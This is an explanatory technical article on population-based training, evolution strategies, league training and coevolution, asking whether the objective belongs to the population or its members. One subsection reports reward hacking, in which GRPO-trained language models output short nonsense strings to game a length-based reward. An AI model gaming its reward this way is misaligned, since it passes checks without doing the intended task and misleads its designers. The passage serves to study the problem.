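# Population-based training, evolution strategies and league training: does the objective belong to the population or to its members?

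## Background: members, populations and four places where an objective can sit

In machine learning, a population-based method trains several models side by side and lets each model's results affect the others. In some methods, weak models copy the weights of strong ones. In others, the models play against one another, or their scores feed into one shared update. Researchers use such methods to tune training runs, to optimise systems whose score has no usable derivative, and to build agents for competitive games. The idea goes back to evolutionary algorithms of the 1970s and has since spread. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) counts evolution strategies, the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar and the merging of finished neural networks as cases of it.

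Each model in the population is a *member*. Training a single model usually involves one formula that defines the objective, but training a population involves several, and they may differ.

### Parameters, rewards and games

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights, which store whatever the network has learned. Researchers treat them as one long vector, usually written θ, so changing a network means moving from one point to another in a high-dimensional space.

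*Gradient descent* is the standard way to find good parameters. The researcher picks a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats this many times. The loss has to vary smoothly with the parameters, but many things people care about, such as games won or puzzles solved, don't vary smoothly.

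*Hyperparameters* are settings that gradient descent does not adjust and that someone has to choose, such as the learning rate (the size of each step) or the network's architecture. Results depend heavily on them, and the best values can change during a run. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) set out to solve this problem in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*.

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent, a model that acts. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. Language models are also trained this way. For example, a program checks the answer to a maths problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

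In *self-play*, an agent's opponents are copies or past versions of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that this approach has produced strategies beyond human expertise in games such as Go, chess and poker, but can also converge on poor ones. Rock-paper-scissors shows one way self-play can fail. An agent that faces only rock learns to play paper, and the next version, which faces only paper, learns to play scissors. The version after that returns to rock, so each version beats the one before it but none is better overall.

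In a two-player *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent, and two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is a mixed (randomised) strategy that plays each move with probability one third. A population can supply this mix even if one member plays only rock, another only paper and a third only scissors. Each member is easy to beat, but no opponent can win on average against a member chosen uniformly at random.

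### Three families of methods

*Evolution strategies* (ES) make many randomly perturbed copies of one parameter vector, score the copies and move the vector towards those that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues applied ES to robot control and Atari games with up to 1,440 parallel workers. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies ES to language models with billions of parameters, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that work on such models has used populations as small as 30.

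In *population-based training* (PBT), complete models learn in parallel. From time to time, a weak model copies the weights and hyperparameters of a strong one, then alters the hyperparameters. Jaderberg's group at DeepMind introduced PBT in 2017, and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to the reinforcement learning of language models.

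*League training* keeps a pool of current and frozen past agents and draws the learners' opponents from that pool. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. DeepMind trained some of the league's members only to find weaknesses in others.

### Four things called "the objective"

A member's *training signal* is the loss or reward used to update its parameters. Gradient descent optimizes only this number, so it has to reflect whatever the designers want from a member during ordinary learning.

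The *selection criterion*, or fitness, is the score that decides which members the method copies, keeps, replaces or weights more heavily. It does not have to be smooth, because the method only compares its values and never differentiates them. Jaderberg and colleagues distinguish this criterion, Q, which is the metric the designers care about, from Q̂, the function the members train on. The two should be correlated but need not be the same. When they trained translation models, Q was BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. Borghi and colleagues call loss and fitness "conceptually different" and note that the loss usually comes from the training data and the fitness from validation data that the member has not trained on.

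A *population measure* is a number for the population as a whole, such as the average score, the score of the best member, the value of the best mixture in a game, or the *coverage*, which is the share of tasks that at least one member solves. The choice of measure can decide whether a method looks worthwhile. Xu and colleagues trained eight language models with PBT on a collection of logic puzzles and compared them with eight independent runs that used the same training budget. The PBT population averaged 77.59% on the test puzzles, against 75.40% for the independent runs. Among the members with the lowest validation scores, the gap was four points (77.03% against 73.03%), but among those with the highest it was only 0.12 points (78.12% against 78.00%). With these carefully tuned starting settings, someone who wanted one good model would have gained almost nothing from PBT. When the researchers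 deliberately started from poor settings, PBT's best member scored 76.74% and the best independent run scored 45.86%.

The last is the *output rule*, which determines what the designers keep when training ends: the best member, a designated member, an average or a mixture. The original PBT returns the member with the highest fitness, while the language-model version returns the whole trained population. The *population-level target*, which is what designers want from the population, usually combines a population measure with an output rule, because a high average matters little to someone who will use one model and delete the rest.

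These four can be the same, or nearly the same. In the version of ES that Salimans's group used, each update aims to raise the average score of the perturbed copies, so one function serves as both fitness and population measure, and no copy has a training signal of its own. Researchers can also keep the four separate on purpose. In the language-model experiments just described, the models learned from a reward on each attempt, copying was based on a validation score, and the researchers used the test set only for reporting.

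Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu (2026), in *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, note that designers can set the objective separately for each individual or once for the population, for example as its best or average quality. If every member receives the population measure as its reward, one number reflects many decisions by many individuals, and it becomes unclear which decisions deserve the credit or the blame.

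### Two populations and three tasks

A toy example shows how the four differ. It has three tasks and two populations of two members each. In population A, both members solve tasks 1 and 2. In population B, one member solves tasks 1 and 2, and the other solves only task 3.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| First member solves | tasks 1 and 2 | tasks 1 and 2 |
| Second member solves | tasks 1 and 2 | task 3 |
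| Average score | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Best member's score | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Coverage | 2/3 | 3/3 |

A has the better average, and the two tie on their best member. B has better coverage, even though one of its members is worse than every member of A.

Suppose population B goes through a selection step based on each member's individual score. The second member scores 1/3 and the first scores 2/3, so the second copies the first and B becomes A. The average rises from 0.50 to 0.67, which someone watching the average will record as progress, but coverage falls from 3/3 to 2/3. Crediting each member with what the population would lose without it would have blocked the step. By that criterion, either member of A is worth nothing, because the other duplicates it, while the weaker member of B is worth one task.

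Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, built something close to population B out of language models. They trained five policies, each a small set of extra weights on one shared, frozen model, and had each policy give one answer per problem. They measured performance by pass@5, the chance that at least one of five answers is right. The training signal also depended on the group. If m of the five answers were correct, one of the correct policies, picked at random, received a credit of 1 − m/5, and the rest received nothing. A policy that was the only one to solve a problem received 0.8, and no policy received any credit when all five solved it.

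On small 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, the five policies together reached a pass@5 of 80.3%, against 74.2% for a single policy that answered five times. A single answer from one of the five was right only 34.6% of the time, against 40.9% for the single policy. The five often solved different puzzles: all of them solved the same puzzle in only 6.0% of cases, and exactly one did in 44.0%. On an arithmetic task, the weakest of the five was right 15.8% of the time and the single policy 93.4%, yet the five together had the higher pass@5, 99.7% against 95.5%. This trade-off between group and individual performance is common but apparently not universal. On a set of mathematical word problems, the five did better on both measures, although the single policy's training was unstable there, which makes the comparison less clear.

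The same experiment shows that a population's performance depends on its output rule, because members this specialised are only worth having if all of them are used. Mahajan and colleagues took the same five trained policies and, instead of asking each for one answer, drew a policy at random for each of the five answers. Five random draws include all five policies only 3.84% of the time (5!/5⁵). Under this rule, the population did worse than before on all four tasks in the study and worse than the single policy on three of them.

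Coverage also has a weakness as a measure, because a user cannot always benefit from it. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, so one correct answer among five is enough. For many tasks nobody can tell which of the five is right, so someone has to choose a member beforehand. *More Programs or More Rolls?* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what a perfect choice of member for each task could add. It averages the best member's score on each task across the tasks, then subtracts the average score of the best fixed member. This gives 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 for population A and 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for population B.

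Part of that gain can be luck. The members in Xu and colleagues' study were programs that call a language model in different ways, and as a control they ran nine identical copies of one program on 386 maths problems. The copies still showed a gain of 2.16 percentage points by the formula, because repeated runs of the same program do not always give the same answer. When Xu and colleagues trained a selector to pick among eight different programs and a baseline from the text of the question, it gained 0.00 points over a fixed choice. This is one selector on one benchmark, and both groups of programs could solve nearly all of the benchmark's problems given enough attempts, so the result doesn't prove that specialists are useless. But a coverage figure should count in a population's favour only if it is compared with repeated runs of one member and the report explains who picks the answer. If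 nobody can pick, a user of population B has to draw a member at random, solves half the tasks on average, and would have done better with A.

The second member of population B has the worst individual score of the four models in the example, but full coverage is impossible without it. Suppose it was trained only on success at task 3. Then it has achieved everything its training rewarded, and coverage had no influence on its parameters. Coverage was the designers' aim for the pair. In what sense, then, is it an objective of the population, and in what sense of either member? For evolution strategies, PBT and leagues, the answer depends on which of the four places holds the designers' target, and on what the members do when their own training signal rewards something else.

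## Before deep learning: is the answer one individual or the whole population?

The basic tool of evolutionary computing is the *genetic algorithm*, which John Holland introduced in 1975. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and builds new candidates by recombining parts of the ones that scored well, usually with a few random changes. The algorithm doesn't specify how much of the problem one candidate has to solve, and researchers at two universities gave opposite answers for the same kind of program.

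### One rule or a whole rule set

A *learning classifier system* acts on rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that" and learns the rules by trial and error. In the *Michigan* design, each member of the population is a single rule, and the whole population is the solution. In the *Pittsburgh* design, which *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) traces to work by Smith in 1980, each member is a complete set of rules.

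The first working Michigan system was CS-1, which Holland and Judith Reitman published in 1978. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) explains how it assigned credit. Each rule stored a prediction of the reward that usually followed its use. When several rules matched the situation, the program picked one at random from the ten most promising and carried out its action. It also kept a list of the rules that had acted since the last reward. When the next reward came, the program sharply cut the predictions that had been too high and kept or raised the others. After every ten rewards, the genetic algorithm picked two parent rules, favouring those with high predictions, and combined them into a new rule. The new rule replaced an old one, usually one that had rarely been chosen to act.

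A rule's fitness was therefore the reward it predicted for itself, while Holland and Reitman wanted a set of rules that could get through a maze. These two aims could conflict. The maze agent started in the middle, and an internal value determined whether it should go left or right, so the best solution was two general rules, one for each direction. But the genetic algorithm tended to fill the population with variants of a single rule, just as population B turned into population A in the three-task example. CS-1 avoided this by running the genetic algorithm separately for each action, so that "go left" rules competed only with one another.

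In 1980 Holland replaced this way of assigning credit with the *bucket brigade*, named after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Rules now bid for the right to act. A bid depends on the rule's strength, which is the credit it has accumulated, and on how specific its condition is. The winners' bids go to the rules that won on the previous step, and any reward from the environment goes to the rule that acted last. Suppose one rule opens a door and another takes the food behind it. Only the second rule receives the reward, but its bid goes to the first rule each time it acts, so over many rounds the first rule gains some of the credit. Rules that were active together split what they receive equally, which in principle lets several useful rules survive side by side.

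Stewart Wilson's ANIMAT (1985), a simulated animal that searched for food on a grid, used a version of the bucket brigade and found workable paths. But Wilson noted that this version had "nothing which preferentially reinforces the most expeditious classifiers", so a rule on a detour could earn credit just as a rule on the shortest path could. He then gave each rule an estimate of the number of steps left to the food, and the program divided the rule's strength by this estimate when it chose an action.

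Wilson went further in 1995 with XCS, now the most studied Michigan system. A rule's fitness in XCS is how accurately it predicts its reward, so a rule that reliably predicts a small reward can be as fit as one that reliably predicts a large one. The designers still want the system to earn reward, but they no longer select individual rules by how much they earn.

A Pittsburgh system avoids most of this bookkeeping. The program gives each rule set a single score, and the genetic algorithm selects and recombines whole sets. At the end, as *SupRB* (2020) describes, the program returns the set with the highest fitness. A rule that looks useless by itself survives if its set does well. The score used for selection can then be the same one the designers want to maximize, and the other sets matter only as a way of finding the best one. Some rules within a set still contribute more than others, but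 the genetic algorithm identifies them only indirectly, by trying many combinations.

The drawback is computing time. *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that one fitness score can require a whole round of a game, and suggests this as a reason researchers have seldom used the design for reinforcement learning. But Smith (1983), in *Flexible Learning of Problem Solving Heuristics Through Adaptive Search*, tested his system on poker betting and found that it performed about as well as an earlier learning program that relied on extensive built-in knowledge of the game.

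### Sorting networks and their parasites

The designers normally supply a fixed problem in both designs. In *competitive coevolution*, a member's score depends on opponents that are also evolving. Nolfi and Pagliuca treat the term as another name for self-play, and point out that the opponents constantly change the training situations without further work by the designers.

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes the best-known early experiment, an attempt to evolve sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, called exchanges, each of which compares two items in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The fewer exchanges a network needs, the better it is. For lists of 16 items, researchers had lowered the record from 65 exchanges in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and 60 was still the record at the time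 of Hillis's experiment.

Hillis first used an ordinary genetic algorithm, placing 65,536 networks on a grid and letting them evolve for up to 5,000 generations. A network's score was the share of test lists it sorted correctly. The lower-scoring half left no offspring, and the survivors mated with near neighbours. The best network from these runs needed 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 design. One or a few solutions spread early and took over the population. In addition, almost all viable networks passed most of the tests after a few generations, so the scores no longer distinguished good networks from better ones.

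He then added a second population, the "parasites". Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored one point for each list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, the tests that exposed it spread, and those networks lost their advantage. The best network from these runs needed 61 exchanges, one more than the record.

Hillis writes that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives only the best result for each method, without the number of runs or the spread. He also gave the networks a head start by beginning the population with a pattern of 32 exchanges that most of the best known designs share. The experiment is good evidence that evolving tests can free a stuck search, but much weaker evidence that evolution could find such a network from scratch.

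Hillis added parasites to get a better network, although a parasite's score rose only when a network failed. He wanted a network that was both correct and short, but neither population's score measured both. He scored the networks only on correctness and controlled their length through the encoding, which allowed between 60 and 120 exchanges.

Unlike most games, sorting also gave him a way to check the result that did not depend on the parasites. A network that correctly sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 items, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to prove that it works.

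### Winning without improving

Without an independent test, a member's score shows only how it did against its current opponents. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) distinguish this perceived performance from performance on an external measure. They designed three simple number games to show how the two can diverge.

In one of these games, each player is a pair of numbers, and higher is better for both. When two players meet, only the number on which they are closer counts. The players P = (2, 9), Q = (6, 8) and R = (3, 6) form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. P and Q are closer on the second number, so P wins by 9 to 8. P and R are closer on the first, so R wins by 3 to 2. Q and R are closer on the second, so Q wins by 8 to 6. A search that starts at Q and accepts any new player that beats the current one can move to P and then to R. Each move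 is a win over the current player, but R is worse than Q on both numbers.

Coevolution can also stall. Noble, of the University of Leeds, lists *disengagement* and over-specialisation among the possible problems in his lecture slides on coevolution. Disengagement happens when one side becomes so much stronger that the scores no longer distinguish between members of the other side. If every network in Hillis's experiment had passed every test, all the parasites would have scored zero, and selection could not have favoured a test that was nearly hard enough over one that was trivial. An over-specialised member has adapted to the quirks of its current opponents and may lose to a simple strategy it has not met.

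Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a partial remedy in 1997, the *hall of fame*. The program stores the best members of past generations, and new members play some of them as well as their current opponents. In the number game, R would meet both P and Q and beat only one of them, while a player such as (7, 10) would beat both. This makes the search less likely to cycle through the same strategies, but the hall contains only strategies the search has already found, so a member can beat all of them and still lose to a new one. The AlphaStar league later used a related method, prioritised fictitious self-play, to choose opponents from its past agents.

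### When a member's gain is also the group's gain

Competitive coevolution sets members against one another. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, both then at NASA, instead studied groups of learners that are all supposed to raise one collective score, *G*, such as the total traffic a network carries. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), they ask what payoff each member should receive so that *G* is high.

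Their first requirement is alignment. A member's payoff is aligned with *G* if it ranks the member's possible actions in the same order as *G* does, for any fixed behaviour of the other members. Any change that raises the member's own payoff then also raises *G*. If all payoffs are aligned and no member can gain by changing alone, the group is at a local maximum of *G*. A better arrangement may exist, but the group can reach it only if several members change together.

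The simplest aligned payoff is *G* itself, paid to everyone. Another is the *difference payoff*:

*Dᵢ* = *G*(everyone) − *G*(everyone except member *i*)

The second term does not depend on what member *i* does, so when *i* changes its behaviour, *Dᵢ* and *G* change by the same amount. This makes the payoff aligned. Wolpert and Tumer call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes it loosely as the change in *G* if the member "had never existed".

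In the three-task example, with coverage as *G*, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Own score | Coverage without this member | Difference payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, either member | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Population B, first member | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Population B, second member | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Selection on a member's own score could turn B into A because that score is not aligned with coverage. The same step lowers the second member's difference payoff from 0.33 to 0, and coverage falls by the same amount. In population A, a member that gives up tasks 1 and 2 to learn task 3 loses half its own score, but its difference payoff rises from 0 to 0.33.

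Difference payoffs are only reliable for one change at a time. Removing either member of A leaves coverage at 0.67, but removing both would cut it to 0, so a program that deleted every member with a payoff of 0 would delete the whole population.

Giving every member *G* as its payoff is already aligned, but members have to learn from their payoffs, and the subtraction makes each member's own effect easier to detect. Wolpert and Tumer tested this on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. In the simplest version, each player chooses one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with *y* guests is worth *y*·e^(−*y*/*c*), which is highest when *y* = *c*, and *G* is the total for the week. If *c* = 6, the sixth guest adds about 0.034 to the value of the night and the seventh takes away about 0.027, so the difference payoff turns negative as soon as the bar is too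 full. A player who receives *G* instead gets about 15.5 when every night has six guests, and has to notice a change of about 0.03 in this total while all the others are also changing their plans.

In the experiments, players rewarded with *G* did adequately in small groups, but their results worsened as the groups grew. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which reward employees when the company does well but give someone in a large company little idea of how their own work affected the share price. With difference payoffs, results worsened much less as the groups grew. Players did better still when the second term of the payoff replaced the member with an average player instead of removing it. This version remains aligned because the replacement doesn't depend on what the member did.

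The difference payoff can take a lot of computation. In the simplest bar problem, a player needs to know only how many people came on its own night. But in a system that develops over time, removing one member at the start can change everything that follows, so the designers may have to rerun the whole system once for each member, with that member removed. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, warn that this may take too much computation to be practical. They avoid the extra runs by calculating a substitute payoff from the history of the actual run.

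In their simulations with 50 agents, they also tried payoffs that were not exactly aligned with *G* but depended more clearly on the agent's own behaviour. These consistently produced better collective results than the aligned payoffs. In general, no payoff scheme can be perfectly aligned and also make every member's payoff independent of the others. A designer may therefore get a higher *G* by rewarding members for something slightly different from *G*, provided the members can learn from it.

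## Evolution strategies, 2017 to 2026: maximising the average of a cloud of models

Difference payoffs matter when members learn from their payoffs. In evolution strategies (ES), unlike in PBT, the members never learn. Each member is a perturbed copy of a central model. It is scored and discarded within a single training step, and only the central model carries over to the next.

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel published early work on ES in the 1970s. Salimans and colleagues introduced a simplified version in 2017, which researchers later applied to language models.

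### One training step

The method needs a starting parameter vector *m*, a noise scale *s* and a function *F* that scores any parameter vector, for example by the points a policy earns in one game. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program draws *n* random vectors *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ. Each has one entry per parameter, taken from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
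2. It builds *n* copies of the model, with parameters *m* + *s*·*e*ᵢ, and scores each one: *F*ᵢ = *F*(*m* + *s*·*e*ᵢ).
3. It moves the centre: *m* ← *m* + *a* · (1/(*n*·*s*)) · Σ *F*ᵢ·*e*ᵢ, where *a* is the learning rate.
4. It discards the copies and starts again from the new *m*.

A copy with a high score pulls the centre towards itself more strongly than a copy with a low score.

The method is easy to spread over many machines because workers need to send each other only their scores. Each worker has the others' random seeds and can rebuild their noise from them. Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. On 51 Atari games, ES scored higher than the published results of A3C, a gradient-based method, on 23 and lower on 28.

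### What the update climbs

Step 3 looks like a rule of thumb, but it estimates the slope of a definite function, the expected score of a random copy:

*J*(*m*) = E[*F*(*m* + *s*·*e*)] = ∫ *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*

Here *p* is the Gaussian density centred on *m*. If *m* moves, *F*(*x*) stays the same at every point *x*, and only the density changes. The slope of the density with respect to *m* is *p*(*x*)·(*x* − *m*)/*s*². Since *x* − *m* = *s*·*e*, the slope of *J* is

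∇*J*(*m*) = ∫ *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*) (*x* − *m*)/*s*² d*x* = (1/*s*) · E[*F*(*m* + *s*·*e*) · *e*]

Replacing the expectation with an average over *n* copies gives the update in step 3. *J* is smooth even if *F* has jumps or flat stretches, so there is no need to differentiate *F*. This holds even if the reward only records whether an answer is right or wrong, as *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out.

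In practice, the programs change the scores a little before using them. Salimans and colleagues replaced the scores with their ranks so that one extreme copy could not dominate the step. With ranks, a copy that comes first by one point counts as much as one that comes first by a thousand, so the method no longer maximises exactly *J*.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also averages over noise, but the noise is in the actions of one policy. Every random action makes the estimate of the slope noisier, so long episodes are a problem. ES draws its noise once for each copy of the policy, so longer episodes do not add noise in this way.

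The centre's own score, *F*(*m*), is not part of *J*. A program can subtract *F*(*m*) from every copy's score to make the estimate less noisy, but this leaves the expected update unchanged because the noise added to make the copies averages to zero. The user still usually receives *m*, although the output rule that would match *J* is to deliver a random copy.

### A peak and a plateau

Suppose a model has one parameter, and *F* is zero except in two places that are far apart. One is a peak of height 10 and width 0.1, the other a plateau of height 6 and width 4. The best single model is on the peak. *J* depends on how many of the copies land on the high ground:

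| Noise scale *s* | *J* centred on the peak | *J* centred on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

With *s* = 1, only about 4% of the copies around the peak land on it, and the rest score zero. About 95% of the copies around the plateau land on it. The plateau's *J* overtakes the peak's at a noise scale of about 0.06. Above that, a search that maximizes *J* will move away from the best single model to a worse one whose neighbours score higher on average.

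The same averaging gives ES a slope to follow where *F* is flat. At a point on the plateau 1.5 to the left of its centre, the slope of *F* is zero. With *s* = 1, the slope of *J* there is about 2.1, because some copies land beyond the plateau's left edge, where *F* is lower.

For a smooth *F*, a standard approximation gives the size of the gap:

*J*(*m*) ≈ *F*(*m*) + (*s*²/2) · (sum of the curvatures of *F* at *m*)

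On a straight slope the curvatures are zero, so *J* and *F* are equal. On a perfectly quadratic hill the curvature is negative and constant, so the copies score worse than the centre on average by the same amount everywhere, and *J* peaks in the same place as *F*. The two objectives lead to different models only if the curvature varies, in which case maximising *J* favours flatter places. Since the gap shrinks with *s*², a small enough noise scale makes it negligible for any smooth *F*.

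### Donuts and walking robots

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* by comparing ES with finite differences on five two-parameter landscapes. The finite-difference method estimates the slope of *F* at one point by nudging each parameter by a tiny amount.

In the most striking example, the Donut, the score rises towards the middle, but a small hole at the centre scores zero. With *s* = 0.16, ES put *m* in the hole, because most of the copies then landed on the high ring around it. This gave the population the highest average score it could get, but *m*, the model a user would have received, scored zero. With *s* = 0.04 the cloud settled to one side of the hole, and with *s* = 0.002 it settled right at the edge, much as finite differences did.

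On the Narrowing Path, where the score rises along an ever thinner ridge, ES with *s* = 0.12 stopped partway, while finite differences reached the end. But a wide cloud can also help. On a landscape with several small peaks before the highest one, ES with *s* = 0.16 passed over the small peaks, while ES with *s* = 0.002 and finite differences got stuck on the first. ES with *s* = 0.18 also crossed a gap where the score was zero, but stayed put on a control landscape with nothing beyond the gap. Finite differences with momentum, which keeps the search moving in its recent direction, jumped the gap in both cases.

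Lehman and colleagues then turned to the simulated humanoid, whose network has about 167,000 weights. They took ten networks, all scoring about 6,000, from each of three methods: ES with noise of 0.02, a genetic algorithm with mutations of 0.00224 (larger ones had made its training unstable), and TRPO, a gradient-based method that adds no noise to the parameters. They made 1,000 noisy versions of every network, ran each version 100 times, and divided the median noisy score by the original's score. With noise of 0.02, the ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others (p < 0.01). They still kept more when the genetic algorithm's networks received only the smaller noise used in their training.

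This is good evidence that the cloud's objective can shape the model at its centre, but robustness can have other sources. The TRPO networks were significantly more robust than those from the genetic algorithm, even though TRPO had no noise to adapt to. A network could also become robust by growing its weights until the same noise hardly matters. Salimans and colleagues used weight decay, which keeps the weights small, to prevent that. The noise scale also has to stay fixed because, as Lehman and colleagues note, if evolution can adjust its own noise, it can make networks look robust simply by shrinking the noise.

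*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the difference between the ES estimate and a finite-difference estimate goes to zero as the number of copies grows. This is compatible with ES following the slope of *J*, because the finite-difference estimate in that proof uses perturbations of the same size as those of ES. With more copies, both estimates become less noisy and approach the slope of *J*. They approach the slope of *F* only as the perturbation size *s* shrinks.

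### Thirty copies of a language model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Xin Qiu and colleagues used ES to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters (to train existing models further for a particular task), with 30 copies per step. For years before that, researchers had used ES on networks of at most a few million parameters, often with 10,000 copies or more per step, and searching billions of parameters by random perturbation had seemed hopeless.

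Their main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to make a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared ES with two gradient-based methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt and adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. ES had the highest accuracy on all seven models. On a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with ES and to 32.5% with the best version of GRPO. On the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, ES reached 14.4%, while PPO and GRPO reached at most 0.5%.

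Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO won in seven of the eight cases. Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown:

| Countdown accuracy | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
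| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |

The second group's results for ES were as good as the original ones or better, and its results for GRPO were far better. Abdi and colleagues suggest that different implementations, settings or evaluation protocols may explain the change. ES clearly works on language models, but its large lead over reinforcement learning was probably due more to a weak baseline than to ES itself.

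### Is an average harder to cheat?

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* also makes a claim about reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Qiu's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer was in length to the shortest correct one, so a wrong answer of the right length earned the full reward.

GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols when the penalty for drifting away from the original model was weak or absent. A stronger penalty stopped this. ES had no such penalty, yet it never hacked the reward in four runs at each of two noise scales (0.001 and 0.0015). It also changed the model's behaviour less, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. At the 0.0015 noise scale, ES reached a reward of 0.919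 with a KL divergence of 0.81, while the best GRPO setting reached 0.911 with a KL divergence of 1.59.

The proposed explanation is that ES optimizes a distribution of models, and a model that hacks the reward is usually not surrounded by other models that score well, like the narrow peak in the earlier example. If this is right, the population's objective protects the designers from bad members even though nobody has defined what a bad member is.

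But nobody has shown that hacks are narrow. A model that answers every question with one meaningless symbol might keep doing so under a good deal of noise, in which case the hack would be broad and ES would favour it. ES and GRPO also differed in more than the averaging. GRPO picks each word-piece at random during training, which Qiu's team suggest raises the chance of finding a hack, while their ES copies always chose the most likely word-piece. Results from one task and one model aren't enough to tell whether the averaging or the way word-pieces were chosen explains the difference.

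### From thirty copies to a million

Thirty copies is a small population, partly because each copy of a large model needs its own full set of noise. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that needs less computation. Most of a network's parameters sit in large matrices, and EGGROLL builds the noise for each one by multiplying two thin matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 would normally need about 16.8 million random numbers per copy, but with the thinnest matrices possible EGGROLL needs 8,192. The graphics processor can then do the large multiplication with the shared weights in one batch and add a small correction for each copy. This gave a hundredfold speed-up for models with billions of parameters.

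This allowed populations of up to 1,048,576 copies. Sarkar and colleagues used them to train a small language model from scratch whose weights are all 8-bit integers, which rules out ordinary gradient descent. The model reached 3.40 bits per byte on held-out text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a gradient-trained model of a different design.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026) find in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that such restricted noise still leads to mostly the same objective. The expected update is a transformed version of the gradient of the smoothed objective, and on quadratic functions it is exactly the ordinary gradient. Under a simplified model of the reward, the restriction adds about 0.1% to the sampling noise for matrices 4,096 wide. Their variant needs one evaluation per noise direction, where EGGROLL uses two. In fourteen fine-tuning settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters,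 it did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven and significantly worse in none.

### Drift and forgetting

Abdi and colleagues tracked their model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning that was not part of the training, while the model learned Countdown with ES. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its peak. The GRPO model stayed stable. After 500 steps, the ES model had moved about a thousand times as far from its starting parameters as the GRPO model had.

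Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain where this movement comes from. In a model with 4 billion parameters, most directions have no effect on the reward for a given task. In those directions all copies score the same, and the correct update is zero. But 30 random vectors do not cancel exactly, so each step leaves a small random shift, and the shifts add up to a random walk. The expected distance after *T* steps is

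distance² = *a*² · *T* · *d* / *n*

where *a* is the learning rate, *d* the number of parameters and *n* the number of copies. With *a* = 0.00075, *T* = 100, *d* = 4 billion and *n* = 30, the distance comes to 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3, and after 400 steps they measured 173.0 where the formula gives 173.2. GRPO had moved by 1.0 and 1.8.

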